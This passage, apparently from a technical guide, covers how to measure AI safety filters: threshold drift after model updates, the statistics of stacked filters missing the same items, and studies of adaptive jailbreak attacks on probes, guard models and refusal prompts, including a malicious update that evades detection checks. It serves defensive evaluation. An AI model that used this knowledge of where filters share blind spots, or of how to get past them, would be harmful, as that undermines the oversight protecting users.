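Keeping false positives within budget doesn't limit the miss rate, so the operator also has to measure how often the filter misses prohibited items. Those items have to come mainly from tests, because they are too rare among the requests the filter passes. The invented input filter passes about 995,000 requests a day, of which 20 are prohibited, so a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 to find one. The operator should report the miss rate for each kind of harm and each kind of attack, and these rates need intervals too. *BioFirewall* reports that its filter caught 63% of dangerous sequences at a 1% false-positive rate, with an interval from 45% to 97.7%.

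If the filter misses too much at the chosen threshold, the operator can allow more false positives or get a better filter. Some filters use examples for comparison, and the operator can also try changing those, but Tehabsim and colleagues showed that this can make a filter worse at catching other attacks. Adding examples of one family of attacks raised a detector's catch rate for that family on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered both rates.

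### When the guarded model changes

An operator may set a threshold correctly and then replace the model the filter depends on. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how this affects linear probes. They trained each probe on the activations of one public model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied both, unchanged, to a newer version of the model. They made 18 comparisons covering 16 updates, averaging each over five versions of the probe and 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts.

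A threshold counted as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubled, and as failing open if the rate fell by half or more. In the first group of nine comparisons, most updates turned a base language model into one that follows instructions, and the threshold failed closed in eight. In the second group, where nearly all the models already followed instructions, two thresholds failed closed, one failed open and six did neither.

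The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-following version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model replaced the base model. AUROC fell only from 0.9170 to 0.9112. In a service with a million requests a day, that would mean about 150,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The increase was larger for harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In one layer of the same model, the probe flagged 48% of them, up from 5%.

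In every comparison that failed closed, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, so the failure affected harmless users. The comparison that failed open, an update from one instruction-following version of Mistral to the next, is more worrying for security. The probe caught 36.5% of harmful prompts after the update, down from 73.8%, while AUROC again barely changed, from 0.9776 to 0.9733. A published set of rules for detecting outdated probes uses only AUROC and flagged none of the 18 comparisons.

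AUROC doesn't detect these failures because an update can shift and stretch all the scores together. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the update moves the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.3, the threshold is about 1.02 standard deviations above the new mean and flags about 15%. If the scores of prohibited prompts shift and stretch in the same way, every prompt keeps its place in the ranking and AUROC doesn't change.

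Shire and Kim tested this explanation by predicting the new false-positive rate from the change in mean and standard deviation. In the second group, where they had recorded their predictions in advance, the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate in 90.5% of 63 measurements across different layers. This fell to 77.3% in the 22 measurements where the rate had changed appreciably.

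The same idea gives the operator a check that requires no new labels. After an update, the operator runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimates the false-positive rate from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of their scores. Across 156 measurements in the first group, an alarm for a doubling or halving of the estimated rate caught 91.8% of the failures and cleared 89.8% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC caught 1.9% of the failures. Counting how many stored prompts now score above the threshold worked about as well as the normal-distribution estimate, catching 93.6% and clearing 88.6%, so I see no strong reason to prefer the estimate.

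Once the operator finds that the rate has moved, they can reset the threshold using the stored harmless prompts. In all nine comparisons of the first group, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old miss rate, however. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update.

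Using live traffic instead of the stored prompts is riskier. For example, an operator could set the new threshold so that the probe flags the same share of traffic as before. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic during the update, this method raised the threshold to keep the flagged share constant, so the share of harmful prompts caught fell to between 20% and 32%.

The stored prompts need as much protection as the filter. When 1% of the prompts in a corrupted set of 1,000 were harmful, the reset probe caught no more than 1.7% of harmful prompts. The operator should restrict who can change the set, keep a verified copy, and have people read the highest-scoring prompts before each reset.

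A malicious supplier of the update is harder to detect. In three of five trials, the supplier reduced detection of one kind of harm without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. Testing on a small secret set of labelled harmful prompts revealed every case, but Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it.

The study covers open models with at most 9 billion parameters, so its failure rates may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial services. The two groups differed in prompt format as well as the kind of update, so the results don't show which kind of update is more dangerous. When the researchers read the activations at a different position in the prompt, no threshold in the second group failed closed, and two that had been within the limits or failed closed now failed open. The direction of a failure is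 therefore hard to predict, which is a good reason to measure after every update.

### What to remeasure after a change

Filters that read only text also need new measurements when the guarded model changes, because a new model writes different answers. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard's calibration error ranged from 10.5% on answers from one model to 49.4% on answers from another. Replacing the filter also calls for new measurements. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models for a component that decides when to offer a user help, and the threshold needed for a 2% false-alarm rate varied more than threefold among them.

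The operator can use the following rule for each filter.

| What changed | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model, or the format of its input | Rescore stored harmless prompts, with new answers if the filter reads answers | Rerun the labelled prohibited set, with new answers where needed | Recalibrate |
| Filter, or its comparison examples | Set a new threshold and check it on a separate sample | Rerun the whole set, by kind of harm and attack | Recalibrate |
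| Users, languages or products | Draw a fresh sample from each new group | Add prohibited items in the new languages and forms | Recalibrate |
| Only the share of prohibited requests | No new measurement | No new measurement | Adjust for the new share |
| Policy | Relabel the harmless set, then measure again | Relabel the prohibited set and add items for new rules | Recalibrate on the new labels |

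A policy change needs the most work, because it changes which verdicts count as errors. If the operator starts to allow security research that it used to prohibit, an unchanged filter that still blocks this research will have a higher false-positive rate. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that training a small filter for calibration helped a threshold remain useful with new interfaces and policies, but the operator still has to measure whether its own threshold does.

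The operator should finish these measurements before releasing a changed model or filter. Because traffic often changes without warning, the operator should also repeat the false-positive check on a schedule and whenever the daily number of flags moves sharply. Nearly all flags in the invented service are false alarms, so their number is useful for detecting changes in the false-positive rate but not for detecting attacks. If prohibited requests doubled from 100 to 200 a day, the input filter's flags would rise only from about 5,080 to 5,160, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily variation.

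## Calculating the failure rate of combined stages

The operator of the invented text service now has error rates for each stage and wants the rates for the whole pipeline. The input filter misses 20% of prohibited requests, the model complies with 30%, and the output filter misses 10%. The simplest calculation assumes that the misses are independent, which means that a miss at one stage doesn't change the probability of a miss at another. The breach rate is then

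0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6%,

so 100 prohibited requests a day would lead to 0.6 breaches, or about four a week. The service answers a harmless request only if all three stages pass it, so the false-refusal rate is

1 − (0.995 × 0.99 × 0.997) = 1.8%,

or about 17,900 requests a day. Both calculations assume independence, but the breach rate depends on it far more.

### How wrong the product can be

A breach has to get past the output filter, which misses only 10 of the 100 prohibited requests. So there can be at most 10 breaches a day, and there will be exactly 10 if the other two stages also miss all 10 of those requests. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of filters that check an AI agent's actions before they run, uses the same limit: layers together can't miss more than the best layer misses alone.

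For the lower limit, it's easier to count what the stages catch. They catch 80, 70 and 90 requests, or 240 in total, which is more than enough to cover all 100 requests at least once. The breach rate could therefore be zero. For n stages with miss rates p₁ to pₙ,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ breach rate ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

The lower limit on the combined failure rate is above zero only when the stages are very poor. For example, if two filters each miss 60% of unsafe outputs, at least 20% of unsafe outputs must get past both.

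Without assuming independence, the operator knows only that the breach rate is between 0 and 10%. The upper limit is about 17 times the estimate obtained by multiplying the stages' rates. The false-refusal rate is much less uncertain. It must be between 1%, the rate for the model alone, and 1.8%, the sum of the three stages' rates, which is about 10,000 to 18,000 requests a day. Overlap between the stages' errors reduces false refusals, because two stages that stop the same harmless request cause only one refusal, but it increases breaches.

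These limits hold only if the operator measured all three miss rates on the same prohibited requests. The output filter's miss rate is hard to measure this way because the model refuses most of those requests, leaving few answers to test the filter on. Testers can use a model without refusal training to answer the refused requests, but the pipeline's own model might have written different answers.

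### Measuring each stage on what reaches it

The operator can avoid the independence assumption by measuring each stage only on what the earlier stages let through. The breach rate is then

P(input filter misses) × P(model complies, given that the input filter missed) × P(output filter misses, given that both earlier stages missed).

This formula, the chain rule of probability, is exact. Suppose the operator sends 1,000 prohibited requests through the service. The input filter passes 200, the model complies with 100 of them, and the output filter misses 40 of those answers. The breach rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4%, nearly seven times the 0.6% from the simple product.

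The new figures are consistent with the old ones. If the model complies with half of the 200 requests that pass the input filter and would comply with a quarter of the 800 that don't, its overall compliance rate is still 300 in 1,000, or 30%. But in the running service, the filter blocks those 800 before they reach the model. The remaining 200 are not a random sample, because many passed the filter with wording that hides their purpose, and the same wording may mislead the model.

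Conditional rates also depend on the settings of earlier stages. If the operator tightens the input filter, fewer prohibited requests reach the model, but those that remain will probably be harder to recognise. Multiplying the input filter's new miss rate by the model's old conditional rate would make the service look safer than it is. After changing one stage, the operator therefore needs to measure every later stage again.

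Fewer items reach each successive stage, so the last rate is the least certain. The output filter's 40% rate is based on only 100 answers, so its 95% interval runs from about 30% to 50%, even though the test started with 1,000 requests.

The chain rule also works with upper limits in place of exact rates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* to guarantee a minimum reliability for a long series of reasoning steps without assuming that the steps are independent. Similarly, an operator who can show that the three conditional miss rates are at most 25%, 60% and 50% knows that the breach rate is at most 7.5%.

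### Expressing the overlap as a correlation

The chain rule gives the breach rate but doesn't directly show whether two filters tend to miss the same items. For that, the analyst gives each filter an indicator that equals 1 when it misses an item and 0 when it catches it. The correlation between the two indicators is phi (φ). If the filters have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of items that both miss is

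p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This follows from the definition of correlation. The joint miss rate exceeds p₁p₂ by the covariance of the indicators, and φ is that covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two filters have miss rates of 20% and 10%, and the correlation between their misses is φ = 0.4. Together they miss 0.02 + 0.4 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6.8% of items, compared with 2% if their misses were independent. The second filter misses 34% of what the first lets through, not 10%. It's still worth having, because it reduces the miss rate from 20% to 6.8%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) also argue in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that a positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second filter without removing it.

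Phi often can't reach 1. In this example the joint miss rate is at most 10%, so φ is at most (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.12 = 0.67. In general, when p₁ is the smaller miss rate,

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

The maximum possible φ is very low when two filters have very different miss rates. If one misses 1% and the other 50%, φ can't exceed 0.10, so a value of 0.10 means that the weaker filter misses everything the stronger one misses. Readers used to ordinary correlations might mistake that value for near independence. Yang therefore reports both φ and φ divided by its maximum.

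Knowing φ for every pair of filters doesn't give the breach rate for three filters. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of prohibited request. All three filters miss the first kind, and each of the other kinds gets past a different single filter. Each filter then misses half of all requests, and any two filters both miss a quarter, so every φ is zero. Multiplying the three miss rates gives a breach rate of 12.5%, but 25% of requests actually get past all three filters.

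The formula also requires both filters to examine the same item. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, a deployed pipeline runs its stages in sequence, and one stage may change what the next receives. If a rewriter runs between two filters, a φ calculated from the user's original text doesn't describe how the filters fail in deployment.

### Arithmetic for a cascade

In an escalation cascade, a miss by either tier lets the item through. If the first tier misses 5% of prohibited items and the second misses 10%, and the misses are independent, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% and misses 14.5%. If either tier could block an item on its own, the miss rate would be 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so using that formula for a cascade understates the miss rate by a factor of 29.

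Overlapping misses make a cascade better. Its miss rate is

p₁ + p₂ − P(both miss),

which here lies between 10%, if the second tier would also have missed everything the first one misses, and 15%, if the tiers never miss the same item. With φ = 0.4, it is 11.9%. Assuming independence is therefore slightly pessimistic when the tiers have similar weaknesses.

A cascade blocks a harmless request only if both tiers flag it, so overlapping errors raise the false-positive rate. If the tiers would flag 5% and 2% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, the false-positive rate is 0.1%, or about 1,000 requests a day in the hypothetical service. With overlapping errors, the rate could be as high as 2%, or 20,000 a day. The true rate will probably exceed 0.1%, because a question that triggers one filter often contains something that triggers the other.

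If this cascade replaced the invented service's input filter, the breach rate would be 0.145 × 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.44%, assuming the stages fail independently. Anthropic's cascade with a probe uses the scores of both tiers to make the final decision, so the second rate in the calculation must be the miss rate of that combined decision on escalated items.

Some filters send doubtful items to a human reviewer instead of another filter. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of prohibited items, passes 12% and sends 8% to a reviewer, who wrongly approves a share r of them. The miss rate is 12% + 8% × r, which is between 12% and 20%. In Yang's tests, one language model sent 47 of 560 prohibited actions for review. Counting reviews as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions, and Yang had no data on what reviewers would have decided.

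### Why separately built filters miss the same items

Engineers met the problem of shared failures in critical software during the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several teams independently write the same program, and the system takes a majority vote on the results. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs written independently don't necessarily fail independently, contrary to what supporters had hoped.

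They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write for a task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on it, which later authors call the *difficulty* of x. If someone picks two programs at random, both fail on a given x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that might arrive gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E[θ] is the average failure rate of one program and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty between inputs. The first term is what multiplication gives. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. In every other case, two programs fail together more often on average than multiplication predicts, even though the teams worked independently. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is also more likely to fail.

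The same reasoning applies to filters. Suppose 80% of prohibited attempts are easy to catch and 20% are hard. Each of two filters misses 5% of the easy attempts and half of the hard ones, and the filters' errors are independent within each group.

| | Share of attempts | Each filter misses | Both miss | Contribution to the joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.2% |
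| Hard | 20% | 50% | 25% | 5.0% |
| All | 100% | 14% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

The two filters together miss 5.2% of attempts, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates gives 0.14 × 0.14 = 2.0%. About 96% of the attempts that pass both filters are hard, so a third filter of the same kind would miss 48% of the attempts that reach it, even though it misses only 14% of all attempts. The breach rate with three filters would be 2.5%, about nine times the 0.27% from multiplication.

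The table also shows that improving a filter on hard attempts can lower the joint miss rate much more than improving it on easy ones. If one filter stopped missing easy attempts, its own miss rate would fall from 14% to 10%, but the joint rate would fall only from 5.2% to 5.0%. If it instead missed only a quarter of hard attempts, its reported miss rate would be nearly the same, at 9%, but the joint rate would fall to 2.7%.

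Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect of shared difficulty for a hypothetical range of difficulties in which a single program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. To get below one failure in a billion, majority voting would need 5 programs if failures were independent, but 17 if the programs found the same inputs difficult. They had no measurements of real difficulty, so the example shows only how large the effect can be. Adding programs to a majority vote can even raise the failure rate, because most of them may be wrong on the hardest inputs. Adding a stage that can only block doesn't have this drawback, because it never causes an earlier stage to miss more.

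The closest match to a veto pipeline is a safety system with two channels, either of which can shut down a plant. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example in which 99% of demands never cause a failure and the rest are often difficult. A single channel fails on 0.58% of demands and both fail on 0.37%, over 100 times the rate predicted by multiplying their individual failure rates. They also explain that the model can't estimate the reliability of a particular system, because finding θ(x) would take many independently written programs and the formula describes only the average pair. An analyst of safety filters can at least run a prompt through a dozen public guard models and count how many miss it, but the count gives only a rough idea of difficulty because models trained on similar data aren't independent draws from a population.

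### The experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

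The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 tests, less than 1% of the total. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one program would have failed on fewer than 130 tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance.

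About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. Others forgot that three points can lie on a line in two orders. Common faults affected programs from both universities, so distance didn't prevent them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which would fit Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

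Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the method. According to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the critics objected to the small problem, the limited testing and the lack of a strict development process, and cited a UCLA experiment with six programs in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that the number of identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, some programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated.

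I think Knight and Leveson had the stronger case, because the UCLA group hadn't published a statistical test of independence. A larger NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected independence. It used 20 programs and a development method close to the one the critics preferred, and one of the critics took part.

Redundancy still helped in the original experiment. The average program failed on 0.07% of tests, and the average three-program voting system failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the voting systems would have failed on only about 0.0001%. However, Littlewood and colleagues note that some three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The experiment covered one small programming task, so its numbers can't be applied to safety filters, but it's good evidence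 that developing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

The problem is worse for extremely reliable systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for such systems. An operator who multiplies three tiny miss rates to claim one breach in a billion attempts has the same problem, because no practical test would contain enough attempts that get past all three filters to check the claim.

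### Choosing filters with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that all teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens when a project forces its teams to work differently, for example by using different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate is

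E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both filters and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two filters both miss a request less often than they would if their errors were independent. In the next table, half of the prohibited requests are disguised and half are in rare languages. The operator already has a filter that misses 5% of the disguised requests and 35% of those in rare languages, and is choosing a second one. Within each half, the two filters' errors are independent.

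| Second filter | Misses of disguised requests | Misses in rare languages | Its average miss rate | Both filters miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | 5% | 35% | 20% | 6.25% |
| No particular weakness | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Opposite weakness | 35% | 5% | 20% | 1.75% |

All three candidates have the same miss rate, so a benchmark that reports only the average couldn't distinguish between them. Littlewood and Miller derived the best way to distribute different methods among the components of some systems that work as long as one component works. A veto pipeline likewise needs only one stage to stop an attempt.

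### Common causes and the beta factor

Two filters can also fail together from a common cause. They may run on the same overloaded server and fail open, or receive text that the same faulty component has cut short. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a simple way to include such causes using the *beta factor* (β), the probability that, when one component fails, a common cause has made the others fail too.

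For two filters with the same miss rate p, a common approximation is

P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers misses with a common cause, and the second covers the rest, which are assumed to be independent. If p = 10% and β = 0.2, the joint miss rate is about 2.6%, compared with 1% under independence. If p falls to 1% with β unchanged, the joint rate is about 0.21%. Reducing each filter's miss rate tenfold therefore reduces the joint rate only about 13-fold, compared with 100-fold under independence.

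Littlewood cites hardware studies that found values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. In one example, a system that needs two of its three components to work is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail 18 times in 1,000, but with a realistic allowance for common causes, each could fail only 5 times. Applying the hardware range to safety filters would require evidence, since their failures have different causes.

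Littlewood also doubted that β stays constant as components improve. Suppose the filters' developers reduce p from 10% to 4%, but only by fixing misses that the filters don't share. The shared misses still make up 2% of all items, so β rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the joint rate falls only from 2.6% to 2.0%. An operator who kept using β = 0.2 would predict 0.9%. Littlewood found little hard evidence on how β changes in practice, so the operator should re-estimate β after each major improvement.

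### What an adaptive adversary changes

All these calculations describe a particular set of attempts. An adaptive adversary changes the set, and this affects some assumptions more than others.

| Method | What it assumes | What the adversary can break |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Misses are independent across all attempts | Independence, by using tricks that work on several stages |
| Upper and lower limits | All miss rates come from the same attempts | Only the rates; the limits hold if the operator uses rates under attack |
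| Chain rule | The operator measured each stage on what reached it | Only the rates, as above |
| Phi formula | Both filters examined the same items | Both φ and the miss rates |
| Eckhardt and Lee | Random choice of filters from one population, and attempts from a fixed distribution | The fixed distribution |
| Littlewood and Miller | As above, with a separate population for each method | The fixed distribution, and with it any negative covariance |
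| Beta factor | A stable share of misses has a common cause | The stable share, by seeking out or triggering the cause |

In the example with easy and hard attempts, a change in the distribution of attempts can raise the breach rate almost fivefold. If the attacker learns to recognise hard attempts and sends only those, each filter misses 50% of them and the breach rate rises from 5.2% to 25%. But φ falls from 0.27 to zero, because all attempts are now equally difficult and the misses are independent. A low φ is therefore reassuring only together with miss rates measured on attempts like those the service will face.

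Alotaibi and Ahmed identify another easy mistake with adaptive attacks, which is to attack each filter separately, record which prohibited goals were achieved, and calculate φ from the two lists. Because the attacks on each filter used different prompts, this φ measures whether the same goals are vulnerable, not whether the same prompt gets past both filters. Suppose testers achieve the same 40 of 100 goals against each filter, but every successful prompt against one fails against the other. The two lists match perfectly, so φ = 1, and the formula would give a joint miss rate of 40%. If the testers then sent those prompts through both filters, none would pass. The pipeline could still be unsafe, because an attacker facing both filters can look for new prompts that pass both.

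## Measuring whether filters fail together

Developers stack filters in the hope that each will catch what the others miss, but until 2026 hardly anyone had measured whether this happens. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards, separately and together, on two open models. Yang tested whether a set of written rules and four language models acting as judges caught dangerous actions by AI agents. The two studies measured different things, and their results seem to disagree. Most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards failed on largely the same requests, while Yang detected no overlap between what the rules missed and what the judges missed. An analyst has to decide which study's measure to use.

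### Three quantities

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people often confuse. Here, a *behaviour* is one harmful thing a test asks for, however the attacker words the request.

| Quantity | What the tester does | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability by behaviour | Attacks each safeguard separately, with prompts made for that safeguard | Whether attackers can get the same behaviours past both safeguards |
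| Co-failure on the same prompt | Gives the same prompts to every safeguard | Whether one prompt gets past both |
| Residual of the assembled stack | Attacks all the safeguards working together | What the operator actually faces |

The formula for the joint miss rate requires data on how often safeguards fail together on the same prompt, so it can't use results from attacks on each safeguard separately. Neither those results nor the joint miss rate gives the residual risk of the assembled stack. The stack may be harder to beat than separate tests suggest, because one prompt has to get past every safeguard. It may also be easier, because one safeguard can change the text that the next one receives.

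### Repeating the attack with no safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards were:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable;
- an odd-token filter, which looks for unusual characters and fragments without using a model;
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which checks both requests and answers;
- two linear probes, one on an early layer of the guarded model and one on a middle layer;
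- a refusal prompt, a standing instruction that makes the model readier to refuse;
- an aggregator, which runs several slightly altered copies of a request and returns an answer of the majority type, refusal or compliance.

They used 100 behaviours from a public benchmark and an automated attacker that knew which safeguard it faced. The main model was Vicuna-7B, from 2023, which they chose because it rarely refuses requests, and nobody can measure whether two safeguards fail together if one of them never fails. Each filter with an adjustable threshold flagged about 1% of a separate set of 805 general instructions.

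Over three independent runs, the attack succeeded on 74% of behaviours with no safeguard. It succeeded on 72% to 75% with any one of five safeguards, on 65% with the aggregator and on 3% with the guard model. For the fifteen pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, the φ correlation between which behaviours the attack succeeded on ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These values look like strong evidence of shared blind spots.

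Alotaibi and Ahmed then compared the three runs that attacked the model with no safeguard. The average φ between pairs of runs was 0.620. No filter was present, so this correlation can only come from the attack succeeding on mostly the same behaviours each time. With a success rate of 74%, a φ of 0.620 means that both runs succeed on about 67 of 100 behaviours, compared with 55 if the runs were independent.

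Five of the fifteen pairs had a φ above 0.620, but by at most 0.026. The three values averaged to get 0.620 differed by up to 0.094, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond what the attack produces without them. It also doesn't show that the safeguards are independent, since every φ in this group is far above zero.

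The pairs that include the guard model have the opposite problem, in that a low φ can hide shared failures. Their φ was between 0.01 and 0.11, which is close to the value for independence. The guard model let through only 3% of attacks and the likelihood filter 72%, and with those rates φ can't exceed about 0.11. The φ between these two safeguards was 0.110, so the attack beat the likelihood filter on practically every behaviour on which it beat the guard model.

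### How much difficulty explains

Some behaviours are easier to get out of the language model than others, and this alone makes safeguards fail together, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded with no safeguard, and the average φ for the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the original value. A statistical model in which the safeguards shared only difficulty produced a φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

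On the second model, Llama 2 7B, which refuses much more often, the same adjustment removed only 34%, so the share that difficulty explains can't be carried over from one model to another. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded on about 15% of behaviours, so φ could change considerably if the attack's outcome differed between runs on only a few of them. After two runs, φ without a safeguard was 0.504, and no pair exceeded it. After the third run, the average fell to 0.304, and eight pairs exceeded it. An operator who stopped after two runs would have wrongly concluded that no pair exceeded the no-safeguard value.

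### Giving every safeguard the same prompts

To measure whether safeguards fail together, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the final prompts from one run of each attack, including the attack on Vicuna with no safeguard. They gave all 800 prompts to every safeguard and to the bare model.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | φ with the bare model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 73.5% |
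| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Odd-token filter | 7 | 0.981 | 72.8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.942 | 71.1% |
| Refusal prompt | 0 | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| Aggregator | 0 | 0.440 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 | 1.4% |

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe have a φ of 1 with each other because neither blocked anything. Each also has a φ of 1 with the bare model, which has no safeguard. Without the column for the bare model, an analyst might wrongly conclude that the filter and the probe share a blind spot. Four of the seven safeguards barely changed the outcome on attacked prompts.

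These four safeguards can be useful in other situations. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, and the likelihood filter blocked every prompt from a different kind of attack. They stopped almost nothing here because the attacker had adapted. A φ calculated from such safeguards reflects where their thresholds sit relative to the attack and doesn't show whether their mechanisms differ.

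A safeguard can also block many prompts and still add little protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its φ with the bare model was 0.965, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The odd-token filter blocked only 295, but its φ was 0.520, so its blocks changed many more outcomes. The analyst should therefore count only the blocked prompts that would otherwise have succeeded as attacks.

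### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed next attacked the safeguards together on Vicuna. They predicted each result beforehand by counting the behaviours on which the attack had beaten every safeguard in the combination separately.

| Stack | Best member alone | Predicted breaches | Measured breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
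| Likelihood filter and odd-token filter | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Odd-token filter and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

None of the four pairs outperformed the better safeguard in the pair. Stacking six safeguards lowered the breach rate from 65% to 57%, but tests of each safeguard separately had predicted an improvement more than twice as large. Multiplying the six individual breach rates would have predicted a rate of about 14%. The results for all seven show little about how safeguards combine, because the guard model accounted for almost all of the effect.

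The prediction made the stack look safer than it was. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the safeguards, but luck in the attacks probably explains much of it. A behaviour counts as safe in the prediction if any one of the separate attacks happened to fail, whereas an attacker facing the real stack needs only one success. Two runs against the bare model each succeed on about 74% of behaviours, but both succeed on only about 67%, so the same method would predict a breach rate of about 67% for two safeguards that do nothing. It predicts the same rate for the two probes, which changed very little on attacked prompts.

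The gap also appeared on Llama 2, where the attack breached the six-member stack on 6.3% of behaviours, compared with a predicted 1.3%. With the refusal prompt alone, the attack succeeded on 5.3%, so the other five safeguards brought no measurable benefit. All 300 attempts against the seven-member stack failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed report this as no successful attack within their search budget, not as a breach rate of zero.

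### Harmless requests in the assembled stack

The assembled stack also refused more harmless requests than the separate tests suggested. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Of these, 60 were refused by at least one member of the Vicuna stack when the members were tested alone. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no member had refused by itself. It also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests, which came from a benchmark designed to provoke false refusals.

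If every stage only passed or blocked an item, the assembled stack would have refused exactly 60. But the refusal prompt and the aggregator change how the model answers, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The limits on the false-refusal rate in the previous section therefore apply only if no stage alters what later stages receive. Ordinary requests would probably be refused less often than these test requests, which resemble prohibited ones, but a service with such a stack would still be very hard to use.

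### A different attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the measurements with a second kind of automated attack, which tried about a thirtieth as many candidates. Its success rate was much lower against six of the seven safeguards, as expected with so few candidates. Against the guard model, however, it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first attack. The smaller budget can't explain this increase, so the guard model must be weaker against the second kind of attack.

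The pairwise comparison gave the same result as before. With no safeguard, φ between runs was 0.296, and only one of the fifteen pairs exceeded it, by 0.030. But an operator who had tested only the original attack would have expected the guard model to let through one attempt in thirty, whereas the other attack got past it about one time in five. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measurement of overlap describes a particular combination of safeguards, attack and model, and that operators should report all three.

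### How the current version corrects the first

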